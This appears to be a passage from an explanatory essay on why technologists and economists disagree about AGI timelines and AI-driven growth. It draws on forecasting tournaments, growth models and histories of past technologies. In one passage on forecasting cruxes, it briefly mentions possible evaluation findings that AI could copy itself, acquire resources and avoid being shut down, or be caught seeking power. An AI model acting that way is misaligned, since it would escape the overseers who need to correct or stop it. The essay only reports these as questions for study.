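Other critics compare belief in imminent AGI with millennial religion, whose followers expect the present world to end soon in catastrophe or paradise. Kurzweil has encouraged the comparison. When a documentary interviewer asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of AI safety as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

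In late 2025, an effective altruist who expected the AI investment boom to collapse asked the movement to reconsider its belief in imminent AGI, and suggested that millennial predictions have never come true. One person replied that even a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving soon would justify the movement's work on it. Others objected that the money might do more good elsewhere, for example in nuclear disarmament, and that some proposals for controlling AI could themselves be dangerous. The 10 percent argument is a case for funding the work, so it does little to support an estimate of 80 percent.

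A member who found the religious comparison useful gave a better answer to it. Calling a belief millennial does not refute it, but should make people look for the biases that often accompany such beliefs. The record of failed prophecies is a good reason to start with a low prior, but forecasters can then add evidence that prophets lacked. For example, Dan Williams, who is skeptical of imminent superintelligence, points to METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024.

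A critic of the AI boom accused the forecasters behind *AI 2027* of acting like believers in a failed prophecy, who often postpone the date and keep the prophecy, because their date had slipped to 2028 and then 2029. The date has since moved earlier. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, thought in November 2026 that AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. The targets of these forecasts aren't identical, but a group that only postponed its prophecy wouldn't have moved the date earlier.

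### Disagreement at Epoch AI

Erdil and Barnett were colleagues at Epoch, a small forecasting organization, but their timelines differed widely, which suggests that culture does not determine people's forecasts. In their 2025 conversation, they discussed when annual economic growth would exceed 5 percent for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett thought that Erdil was probably the most conservative forecaster at Epoch and that he himself was probably the most aggressive. He also thought that Dario Amodei's timeline was about a third as long as his own.

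They agreed that AI would transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary work, not by making brilliant discoveries. Both also accepted a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines. Erdil explained it with chess. Computers needed roughly a 100,000-fold improvement in computing and software to go from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion. Such a wide range of human ability suggests that evolution never optimized people for chess. Almost anyone can assemble furniture, which suggests that handling objects is a skill evolution did optimize, and one that will be harder for machines to match.

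Erdil put little weight on AI's rapid progress in mathematics because he thought that carrying out plans and adapting to surprises mattered more for the economy, and he saw much slower progress in those skills. He and Barnett had also started from different priors. Before he knew much about AI, Erdil might have guessed that economic growth of 30 percent a year was 200 years away, while Barnett would have said it would come in the late twenty-first century.

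Their disagreement shows that people can work together, read the same research and still reach very different dates. It's weaker evidence against a shared bias, because both men expected more growth than most economists do. Erdil, the more conservative of the two, gave even odds of growth above 5 percent by about 2060. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected half that rate for 2050. Community culture could still have influenced the belief that AI will transform the economy, even if members remained free to disagree about the date.

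Financial interest doesn't easily explain Erdil's position. In 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu were launching Mechanize, a company that plans to automate all work. During the launch, Erdil argued on Patel's podcast that AGI was still three decades away, a forecast that could discourage potential investors.

His timelines have since shortened. In 2023, he thought AI that could do any remote job was about 40 years away, and in 2025 he thought it was about 30. By November 2026, when he worked at Google DeepMind, his median for full automation was 2040. His new employer may have influenced him, but his timelines had started to shorten before he joined, and he had explained why.

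In that November discussion, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would, before 2029, produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil said their timelines had differed by a factor of ten in 2023. Patel found that they agreed on much more than he had expected. They still disagree about whether AI can greatly accelerate its own development without more computing power. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence that it can.

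## How social scientists reason from earlier technologies

Sociologists and economists often forecast AI's effects by studying earlier technologies, whose outcomes are known. But they have to decide which of those technologies resemble AI, and the two disciplines have learned from different ones.

### What promises do

The sociology of expectations studies how predictions about technology affect the people who hear them, whether or not the predictions come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that many ventures in science get their momentum from expectations. Expectations matter most before there is a product, when investors must keep funding something nobody has yet shown to be useful. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, set out a program for the field and argue that expectations attract interest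 and investment, make a project look legitimate, and give people roles in it.

Harro van Lente, who co-wrote that paper, had earlier described how a promise turns into an obligation. Researchers say that a new technology will solve an important problem. Once a funder believes them and pays, they have to show progress toward what they promised. Rival companies and governments may doubt the promise, but they start their own programs because they would be far behind if they ignored it and it came true. Those programs make the technology look even more important. If the results fall short, funders may lose patience with the whole field, including researchers who promised nothing.

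A promise can also come true because it attracts money. Chip makers expected the number of transistors on a chip to keep doubling, assumed that their competitors were planning for it, and spent enough on research to keep up. Investors who expect AGI soon likewise pay for the computing power that might produce it. A sociologist can therefore explain why a forecast spread without knowing whether the date it predicts is too early.

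Research in this tradition also suggests who will be overconfident. Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missile guidance systems found the most certainty among people who were committed to the program but didn't build the systems. The engineers knew the weak points, and outsiders who opposed the program distrusted all of it. AI fits this pattern only partly. Executives such as Dario Amodei make bolder forecasts than the AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey, but nearly all of Anthropic's staff, who are close to the technology, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

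### How regular hype cycles are

Brown, writing about biotechnology, describes scholars and industry as "buffeted between cycles of hype and disappointment". The consulting firm Gartner has drawn this cycle as a single curve since 1995. Expectations climb to a peak after a technical breakthrough, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", then rise gently to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by judgment, and the curve's height isn't measured.

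Researchers who have followed individual technologies find much less regularity. The program for *Expectations in Science & Technology*, a 2003 Expectations Network workshop in Utrecht, listed hype and disappointment "as a general phenomenon" with a question mark. Ten years later, van Lente and two colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concluded that patterns of hype varied a lot. In 2016, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts and found that only a handful of more than 200 technologies had moved along the curve roughly as expected. Over 50 had appeared for only one year.

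This weakens any forecast that depends on knowing where AI is in the cycle, as well as Ferguson's appeal to past hype cycles. Someone who had seen many of them could be right that today's technologists are too optimistic, but they couldn't infer this from the curve, because a technology heading for a crash looks the same at the time as one that will keep growing. Even a crash wouldn't prove the technologists wrong, since internet shares collapsed in 2000 and the internet still went on to change most industries.

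### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a fifth generation of computers, which would draw conclusions from stored knowledge rather than calculate with numbers as earlier generations had. The planners wanted machines that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second, understand speech and pictures, and translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 percent accuracy. A new institute opened in Tokyo in 1982 under Kazuhiro Fuchi, with engineers on loan from the country's electronics companies. It committed to logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows, and to special hardware that would run many such steps at once.

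The announcement alarmed foreign governments because Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in cars and memory chips. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that America could lose its lead in computing without a national program of its own. Feigenbaum believed in the technology and had co-founded two companies that sold it.

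Governments and companies responded. Britain, which had cut support for AI research a decade earlier, started the Alvey program with £350 million. American computer companies formed a research consortium in Texas, and the Pentagon's research agency began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. The Japanese government spent about $400 million. American and British AI researchers therefore gained a great deal from a promise that others had made in Tokyo. Their governments had little evidence that the Japanese approach would work, and paid mainly because they feared what would happen if it did.

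By 1992, the institute had built several working parallel computers, an operating system and a programming language. The fastest machines roughly reached the lower end of the speed target. But ordinary workstations had improved so quickly that few customers had reason to buy special hardware for logic. The project had also produced no system that could translate or converse as planned. The ministry offered the software for free, but few people wanted it.

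The case fits the sociologists' account very well. It also supports Jessica Taylor's warning that predictions of imminent AI attract money, although the comparison with today is limited because the institute had almost nothing to sell, while AI companies have paying customers. Events after 1992 fit the skeptical reading less well. Neural networks, which the project had not relied on, made machine translation and speech recognition good enough for everyday use during the 2010s. The 1982 plan expected these abilities about 25 years too early, but it would also have been wrong to conclude from its failure that machines would never have them.

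### Why useful inventions spread slowly

Economists usually compare AI to general-purpose technologies, which are inventions such as the electric motor that end up changing most industries. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, explained on the podcast Justified Posteriors why this takes so long. He thinks organizations adopt every technology in the same order:

1. Individuals use it for tasks they already do, such as writing an email.
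2. Whole organizations use it for tasks they already do.
3. An organization takes on a new task that the technology has made worthwhile.
4. The new task requires suppliers, regulators or other outsiders to change as well.

Shipping containers belong to the last stage because they needed new ports, ships and trucks. Robotaxis belong there too. Bryan said he had not found any large, established organization that had reached even the third stage with AI for anything important. If he's right, the huge number of people who use chatbots is weak evidence of how soon productivity will rise, because most of them are in the first stage. Electric light was obviously useful, but cities still took decades to install it after Thomas Edison's first commercial power station opened in New York in 1882.

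Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make a similar argument about jobs. Before a new AI capability affects the economy, somebody has to build a product, organizations have to change how they work, and regulators have to allow it. Better models don't remove the limits on how fast each step can happen. They don't extend this argument to harm, because a criminal can use AI to break into a computer without reorganizing a company first. They think the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the labor market but considers AI an abnormal technology in its risks. The same history can thus support a long timeline for economic growth and a short one for serious accidents.

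Acemoglu prefers the example of speech recognition. Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), a Chinese translation of an essay he published in July, recounts that the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95 percent accurate in 1997, but that consumers gained almost nothing from it for the next 20 years. Acemoglu blames corporate takeovers, badly chosen markets and incompatible software.

Accuracy must have mattered too. At 95 percent accuracy, a 300-word letter contains 15 wrong words, and finding them may take longer than typing the letter. Adoption was slow partly because the technology was unfinished. If AI's remaining flaws are similar, its adoption could speed up sharply once researchers fix them, but not if regulators and company procedures are the main obstacle.

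Slow diffusion is also very weak evidence about when AGI will first exist. An AI company that uses its own models to do research needs no new ports and few permits. Bryan asks senior people at these companies when AI will produce a research result as important to the next model as the "Chinchilla" finding of 2022, which showed how to divide computing power between a model's size and its training data. Their answers range from 2027 to 2029. He takes these answers seriously but doesn't expect growth to take off quickly, because he thinks other bottlenecks will hold it back.

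### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024, Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. He multiplied his three figures, for affected tasks, profitable use and labor savings, by labor's share of the cost, which is a little over half:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066.

That is a gain of about 0.7 percent over the whole decade. He then lowered the estimate because he expects smaller savings on harder tasks. In June 2026, Fortune still gave his estimate as roughly 0.55 percent.

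Most of the numbers in Acemoglu's estimate come from early studies of AI, although people often describe the estimate as a lesson from economic history. The 27 percent is an average from two experiments, in which office workers wrote documents with ChatGPT and customer-support agents used a tool built on an older model. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision. Acemoglu was therefore estimating what would happen if companies spent ten years adopting AI that was about as good as the AI of 2023. That was a reasonable way to avoid speculation, but it assumes that AI won't improve much in those ten years, which is where he and the technologists disagree.

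More generous numbers raise Acemoglu's estimate less than we might expect. If companies handed over twice as many tasks to AI and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be about 2.7 percent over ten years. If AI also affected every task in the economy, the gain would be about 13 percent, or a little over one percentage point a year. The formula counts savings on things the economy already produces and leaves out new inventions and faster science. No realistic inputs could make it produce the explosive growth that some technologists expect, so a low result is weak evidence against their forecasts. Aghion and Bunel's higher estimate, which the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares with Acemoglu's, comes from the same formula and has the same limit.

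Acemoglu's view has barely changed since. In the July essay he expects AI to be able to take over less than 5 percent of work within ten years. He argues that its achievements in programming and radiology come from controlled settings where the task is clear. He is forecasting productivity, and he points out that national productivity statistics don't yet show an effect, even though AI has improved so much that a technologist could call his view stubborn.

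### Weak links

The American economy has grown by about 2 percent per person per year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who observes that desktop computers are about 100 million times more powerful than the best machines of the early 1970s, but the people using them are not 100 million times more productive. He explains this with "weak links", the parts of a process that limit the result however good the other parts are. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, exploded in 1986 because cold rubber seals leaked, and improving its other parts would not have prevented this.

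A consultant's work shows how this limits growth. Suppose each project takes eight hours of analysis and two hours of meetings. If AI does the analysis ten times faster, a project takes 2.8 hours, and the consultant finishes 3.6 projects in the time one used to take. If AI does the analysis instantly, the consultant finishes five. Further improvement in the AI's analysis adds nothing, because the meetings still take two hours.

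Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea to the whole economy. If some tasks become free and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)),

where *s* is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The table gives the factor for three shares and three elasticities.

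| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive labor (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited free software would make the country 1 or 2 percent richer. Free cognitive labor would raise output by only 19 percent if σ is 0.3, but would more than triple it if σ is 0.75. A reader who finds the small numbers surprising is disagreeing about σ, which does not depend on AI's abilities.

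The 19 percent figure is also based on displaced workers staying idle, whereas the consultant used the hours that AI freed to hold more meetings. If everyone who did cognitive work moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48 percent, with capital unchanged and σ still at 0.3. Retraining half the workforce would take many years, so 19 percent may be a fair guide to the short run and 48 percent to the long run.

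Jones and Tonetti's full model lets workers and capital move, and it includes the feedback that technologists emphasize, in which automation produces new ideas and the ideas produce more automation. They run it in two ways:

- **AI continues past patterns.** Machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as in American private business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 incomes are 13 percent higher than they would have been at constant growth.
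- **AI breaks with the past.** Machines everywhere improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

(Infinite income means that the equations break down, and that growth would by then be faster than anything the model can describe.)

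These figures are provisional. The February version, whose abstract is in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), projected incomes 19 percent higher in 2060 instead of 13. Jones's slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), raised the fast case's projected growth in 2040 from nearly 10 percent to 13 percent. The historical side of the model depends on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks each industry had automated, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation were half ChatGPT's estimate, machines' minimum advantage over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

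### Objections to the model

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, praises the paper as a study of past automation but doubts that it will change any AI optimist's mind. He sees nothing specific to AI in the model, and thinks a growth economist would have recognized its building blocks ten years ago. He was responding to the February version and quoted its finding that output would be only 4 percent higher by 2040.

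Much of Coey's criticism concerns which tasks new ideas improve. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves work on every task, but he argues that real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where a breakthrough is worth most. A single stock also can't represent AI that specializes in improving AI. Coey would also add digital workers to the model. Human labor limits growth because nobody can manufacture more people, but a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its chips allow. He suspects that AI also helps people with the remaining tasks, whereas the model assumes it only replaces them. Researchers who work with AI, he adds, may have ideas faster than the historical data imply.

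Jones supports the point about bottlenecks when he writes in his slides that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce, which is why inventors would try to remove them. But inventors had the same incentive throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti measured, so the historical rate already includes their efforts. Childcare, for example, has long been expensive, and nobody has automated it. The objection holds only if AI makes inventors better at removing bottlenecks than they used to be. Coey admits that "it takes a model to beat a model" and that he has only suggested extensions.

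In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts Jones and Tonetti's model but rejects their data because the historical series end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical workers around the end of this decade, and economic growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. After that, some weak links would remain, such as energy, but few would involve human labor. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that they think people will still do for decades, including rewiring a renovated building and calming a patient with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, so one of these views should look much less plausible by then.

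### Which past cases count

Jones and Tonetti got very different forecasts from the same model depending on which of two real histories they used. Treating AI like American business as a whole gave slightly faster growth in 2075, while treating it like the computer industry gave infinite incomes before 2060. The set of cases that a forecaster treats as comparable is called a reference class, and choosing it can matter more than anything the forecaster does afterward.

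A base rate is the share of cases in a reference class in which something happened. To estimate how likely AI is to speed up economic growth permanently, we could count Jones's nine examples of great inventions since the 1870s: electrification, antibiotics, the internal combustion engine, airplanes, the internet, vacuum tubes, transistors, semiconductors, and personal computers. None of them raised the long-run American growth rate. Or we could count agriculture and industrialization, the two changes that people who expect transformative AI usually compare it to. Growth sped up after both.

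With so few cases, 0 percent and 100 percent would be absurdly confident. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

estimated chance = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2).

| Reference class | Cases | Growth sped up | Estimated chance for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great inventions since the 1870s | 9 | 0 | 9% |
| Agriculture and industrialization | 2 | 2 | 75% |
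| Both lists together | 11 | 2 | 23% |

Two careful people could use the same formula and true facts and still give answers of 9 and 75 percent.

Each list also has a flaw that helps produce its result. Jones's list begins in the 1870s, when industrialization had already raised growth in America, so it leaves out the best-known case of a technology raising growth. The short list contains two cases that people remember because growth changed. Combining the lists doesn't help much, because the result depends on how finely we divide history. If we counted transistors and semiconductors as one invention and split industrialization into steam power, mechanized textiles and railways, the combined figure would rise from 23 to 36 percent.

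A forecaster could avoid some of this by asking which features of a technology matter. Each of the nine inventions took over some kinds of work and left the rest to people. If AI does the same, Jones's list is the right reference class. If AI can eventually do everything that people do, none of the nine resembles it in the most important respect. So forecasters choose a reference class partly according to how capable they expect AI to become, and then present its base rate as if it were evidence independent of that expectation.

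Growth has stayed at a steady 2 percent because countries have kept adding researchers. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to increase by about 5.5 percent a year to keep growth constant. Growth would fall if AI stopped adding to that effort, and it could rise if AI researchers multiplied much faster than human ones have, but the constant growth rate of the past 150 years does not show which will happen.

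### Modis and the end of the internet rush

Fitting a curve to past data involves the same kind of choice as choosing cases, though it looks more objective. An S-curve starts out looking exponential. Suppose three quantities begin at 1 and initially double every year. The first levels off at 100, the second levels off at 1,000, and the third keeps doubling. After three years they are 7.5, 7.9 and 8, too close to tell apart in real data. After eight years they are 72, 204 and 256. The early data show how fast something is growing but hardly anything about where it will stop.

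Theodore Modis, an S-curve specialist who disputes Kurzweil's exponential, had much more data than that when he forecast internet use. In *The end of the internet rush* (Modis, 2005), he reported that 68 percent of Americans, 45 percent of Europeans and 8 percent of people elsewhere were online. His curve for internet use leveled off at about 72 percent. He wrote that the boom years were over and that significant growth outside America and Europe would have to wait a couple of decades.

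It was a sensible reading of the evidence. Ipsos' *Internet Adoption Slowing* found that the world's online population grew by only 5 percent in 2005, after growing 20 percent the year before. But internet use in the United States later reached about 92 percent. Asymco's *On the Future of the Internet and Everything* (2014) counted 2.5 billion people online at the end of 2012. Even if that included every American and European, about 24 percent of everyone else would have been online, three times the share Modis had recorded seven years earlier.

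Modis was right that internet use would follow an S-curve, as Asymco found it roughly did worldwide, but he set the ceiling too low. In 2005 most people reached the internet through a computer at a desk, and smartphones later brought in many people who would never have bought one. A curve fitted to the earlier data could not have included them. Kurzweil would say that a new S-curve had started on top of the old one. That describes what happened, but no one in 2005 could have used it to predict when the new curve would start.

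### Lists of failed hype

Skeptics often cite technologies that disappointed, such as the Fifth Generation project, supersonic airliners and nuclear power "too cheap to meter". These failures are real, but people chose them as examples because they failed. Technologies that were hyped and then succeeded get left out, because people no longer call the early claims about them hype.

Forecasts that were too low seldom appear on such lists. Elon University keeps an archive of early predictions about the internet, including Forrester Research's forecast of 34.9 million users worldwide by 1998. The actual number was well over 100 million. According to a 1999 article in the archive, predictions of internet use had consistently been too low.

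The distortion can also go the other way. Many technologies fail so quietly that nobody remembers them, like the 50 or more that appeared on Gartner's chart for only one year. Someone who recalls only electricity, the telephone and the internet will think that bold predictions usually come true. To get a fair base rate, a researcher would have to list every technology that people were excited about in, say, 1990, before looking at what became of them.

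### The skeptics' own incentives

Social scientists have career incentives, just as AI company employees do. A historian who shows that AI resembles the telegraph is using years of training that would be less relevant if AI had no precedent. An economist also risks little by being cautious, because a low forecast will look wise if AI disappoints, and most of the profession will have made the same mistake if AI transforms the economy. Sociologists of expectations know that they are part of the process they study. The review *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes technical change as saturated with formal and informal predictions. The prediction that AI is a bubble is one of them, and it also attracts readers and grants.

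These incentives probably exist, but nobody has measured their effect on forecasts, and they clearly don't force agreement. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, reports that over 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement in July that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. Acemoglu signed it, though he kept his low estimate in an essay published the same month. The statement is only about what may happen, so a signatory could still think it unlikely. But if the profession rewarded only debunking, signing such a statement would have been embarrassing. Bryan, who has worked on two surveys of economists and AI researchers, also warns against judging either group by its most famous member. In one sample, he said, Acemoglu was at about the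 first percentile of forecasts and Amodei at about the 99th.

Technologists often suspect that skeptics haven't used the newest models. Academic publishing gives them some reason to, because the AI in a careful experiment is out of date by the time the experiment is published. Acemoglu's estimate and Jones and Tonetti's data both have this weakness. Bryan thinks that in five years nobody will read most of today's experiments.

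Lack of experience can't explain every slow forecast, though. Bryan has written test questions for an AI company and says he is running out of ones that models can't answer. A couple of years ago, he and several other economists visited an AI company and saw systems that the public had not seen. The company's computer scientists asked them how much AI would add to productivity growth through 2030. The economists agreed with the computer scientists about the technology but still answered less than 1 percent a year.

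Kapoor and Narayanan test AI agents themselves. In May they and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. They pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't released the code or the logs, so outsiders couldn't check whether the agents had copied existing software. They also saw the experiment as further evidence that agents can work alone for very long periods without getting stuck.

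## Why exchanging arguments has not closed the gap

If forecasters disagree because each group has missed something the other knows, their forecasts should move closer once they talk. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice, first in a large tournament and then with 22 people who spent eight weeks on a single question. Both times, most participants' forecasts changed little.

### The 2022 tournament

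The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only some of the experts specialized in AI, and others studied nuclear war or biological threats. According to a comment under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

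Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. Then they joined teams, and each team wrote a page giving the best argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower numbers, and the points its members still disputed. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would change other people's views in the right direction.

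The organizers could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, participants could instead win money for persuading others, for forecasting near-term events accurately, and for guessing what other participants would forecast, which is called reciprocal scoring. The best way to predict the forecasts of careful, well-informed strangers is usually to work out the right answer and assume that they will too. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and scored others against real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. In a tournament with two camps, reciprocal scoring also rewards people for learning what the other camp thinks, although they can win without believing it.

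On one question, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the probability that, before 2100, the world economy would in some year be more than 15 percent larger than in any earlier year. Comparing with all earlier years rules out a rebound from a slump. At 15 percent annual growth, an economy doubles in about five years. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster started at 5 percent and finished at 2.5 percent, while the median AI expert stayed at 25 percent. The ratio between the two medians therefore rose from five to ten.

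The experts' figure is less reliable than the superforecasters'. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar puts the superforecasters' final median at 2.75 percent. She gives the 25 percent figure for only five AI experts, who had forecast the question and also answered a survey after the tournament. In that survey, which offered no rewards for accuracy, 23 AI experts answered the same question. Their median was 5 percent and the superforecasters' was 3 percent, so the gap had almost disappeared.

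In the same survey, however, the AI experts' median probability of growth above 15 percent by 2070 was 15 percent, higher than their median for 2100. Growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 can't be lower. If the same 23 people answered both questions, at least one must have contradicted themselves, and probably several did.

Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. When people drop out, a group's median can stay the same even if the remaining members change their minds. The answers to the growth question therefore show that four months of discussion didn't persuade superforecasters to expect explosive growth, but they are weak evidence about AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute did find the same resistance to persuasion across the tournament as a whole, even among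 the most active participants.

Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organizers had spread participants' efforts to persuade each other too thinly over 59 questions. In an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. His main success was with someone who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality, until McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causality. Others complained in comments that feedback took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning, and that complicated disagreements needed a call instead of a comment thread.

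### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute's next study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, dealt with many of these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people skeptical of the danger from AI and 11 concerned about it. In April and May 2023, they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and tried to work out what would change their minds. They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

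The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and by others in the effective altruist community. Open Philanthropy also funded the project, so the funder helped choose one side. The institute wanted people who disagreed strongly, and anyone who knows the usual arguments and still holds an extreme view is probably harder to persuade than most. The study is therefore a better test of whether committed opponents can persuade each other than of whether an undecided economist would change their mind.

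| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Median hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 80 |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 31 |

The concerned group's forecast fell by five points, but not all of that drop was due to the skeptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three told the Forecasting Research Institute that they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

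By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he saw no evidence that the participants would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours on the study instead of 50 or 100.

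Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Skeptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, but they saw only about a 1 percent chance that a group would report one.

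The two groups mostly looked to different evidence that might change their minds. The concerned group's most informative questions tended to be about research on making AI safe, though whether major powers would go to war also mattered to them. The skeptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and about AI systems caught seeking power. AI's near-term effect on the economy and most measures of what AI can do made little difference to either group.

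The two groups' long-term forecasts were surprisingly close on some questions. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88 percent. The skeptics put the chance of AI causing extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the population, within the next 1,000 years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

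The skeptics expected very capable AI this century but thought it would not take over from people until several centuries later. They tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the history of intelligent species, in which the arrival of humans drove many large mammals to extinction. This group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting.

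### Weak arguments and strong starting beliefs

A writer in Asterisk Magazine attributes the continuing disagreement to weak arguments. The writer, who doubts that AI will bring explosive growth and debated the subject in the magazine in 2023, says that people are still repeating the same points about bottlenecks, adoption and the limits of intelligence. On this view, reasonable people shouldn't move far from their starting beliefs when the evidence is weak. Those beliefs come from "a lifetime of evidence", hardly any of which concerns AI.

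Bayes' rule gives the size of a reasonable change. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a certain jump in AI's abilities would have an 80 percent chance of happening in a world headed for explosive growth and a 40 percent chance in any other world. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so seeing the jump doubles the odds of explosive growth. Someone who began at 5 percent (odds of 1 to 19) moves to 9.5 percent (2 to 19), while someone who began at 25 percent (1 to 3) moves to 40 percent (2 to 3).

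| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 5% | Starting from 25% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 14% | 12 |
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 20 |
| 2 | 9.5% | 40% | 30.5 |
| 6.3 | 25% | 68% | 43 |
| 20 | 51% | 87% | 36 |

If one person puts a probability at 5 percent, another puts it at 25 percent, and both agree that new evidence doubles the odds, the gap between them still grows from 20 points to 30.5. To move from 5 to 25 percent, the doubter needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 6.3, and the same evidence moves the other person to 68 percent. A growing gap in percentages therefore doesn't prove that anyone is being stubborn. The skeptics in the 2023 study would have needed much stronger evidence to move from 0.1 to 25 percent. It would have had to multiply their odds by about 330, which is equal to eight or nine independent pieces of evidence that each double the odds.

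Calling an argument weak because it failed to persuade risks circularity, as the writer acknowledges. The essay therefore also examines the arguments themselves, including economists' growth models that produce either explosive or ordinary growth depending on their assumptions. Both sides would expect such a model to exist whoever was right, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, which makes it weak evidence for either side.

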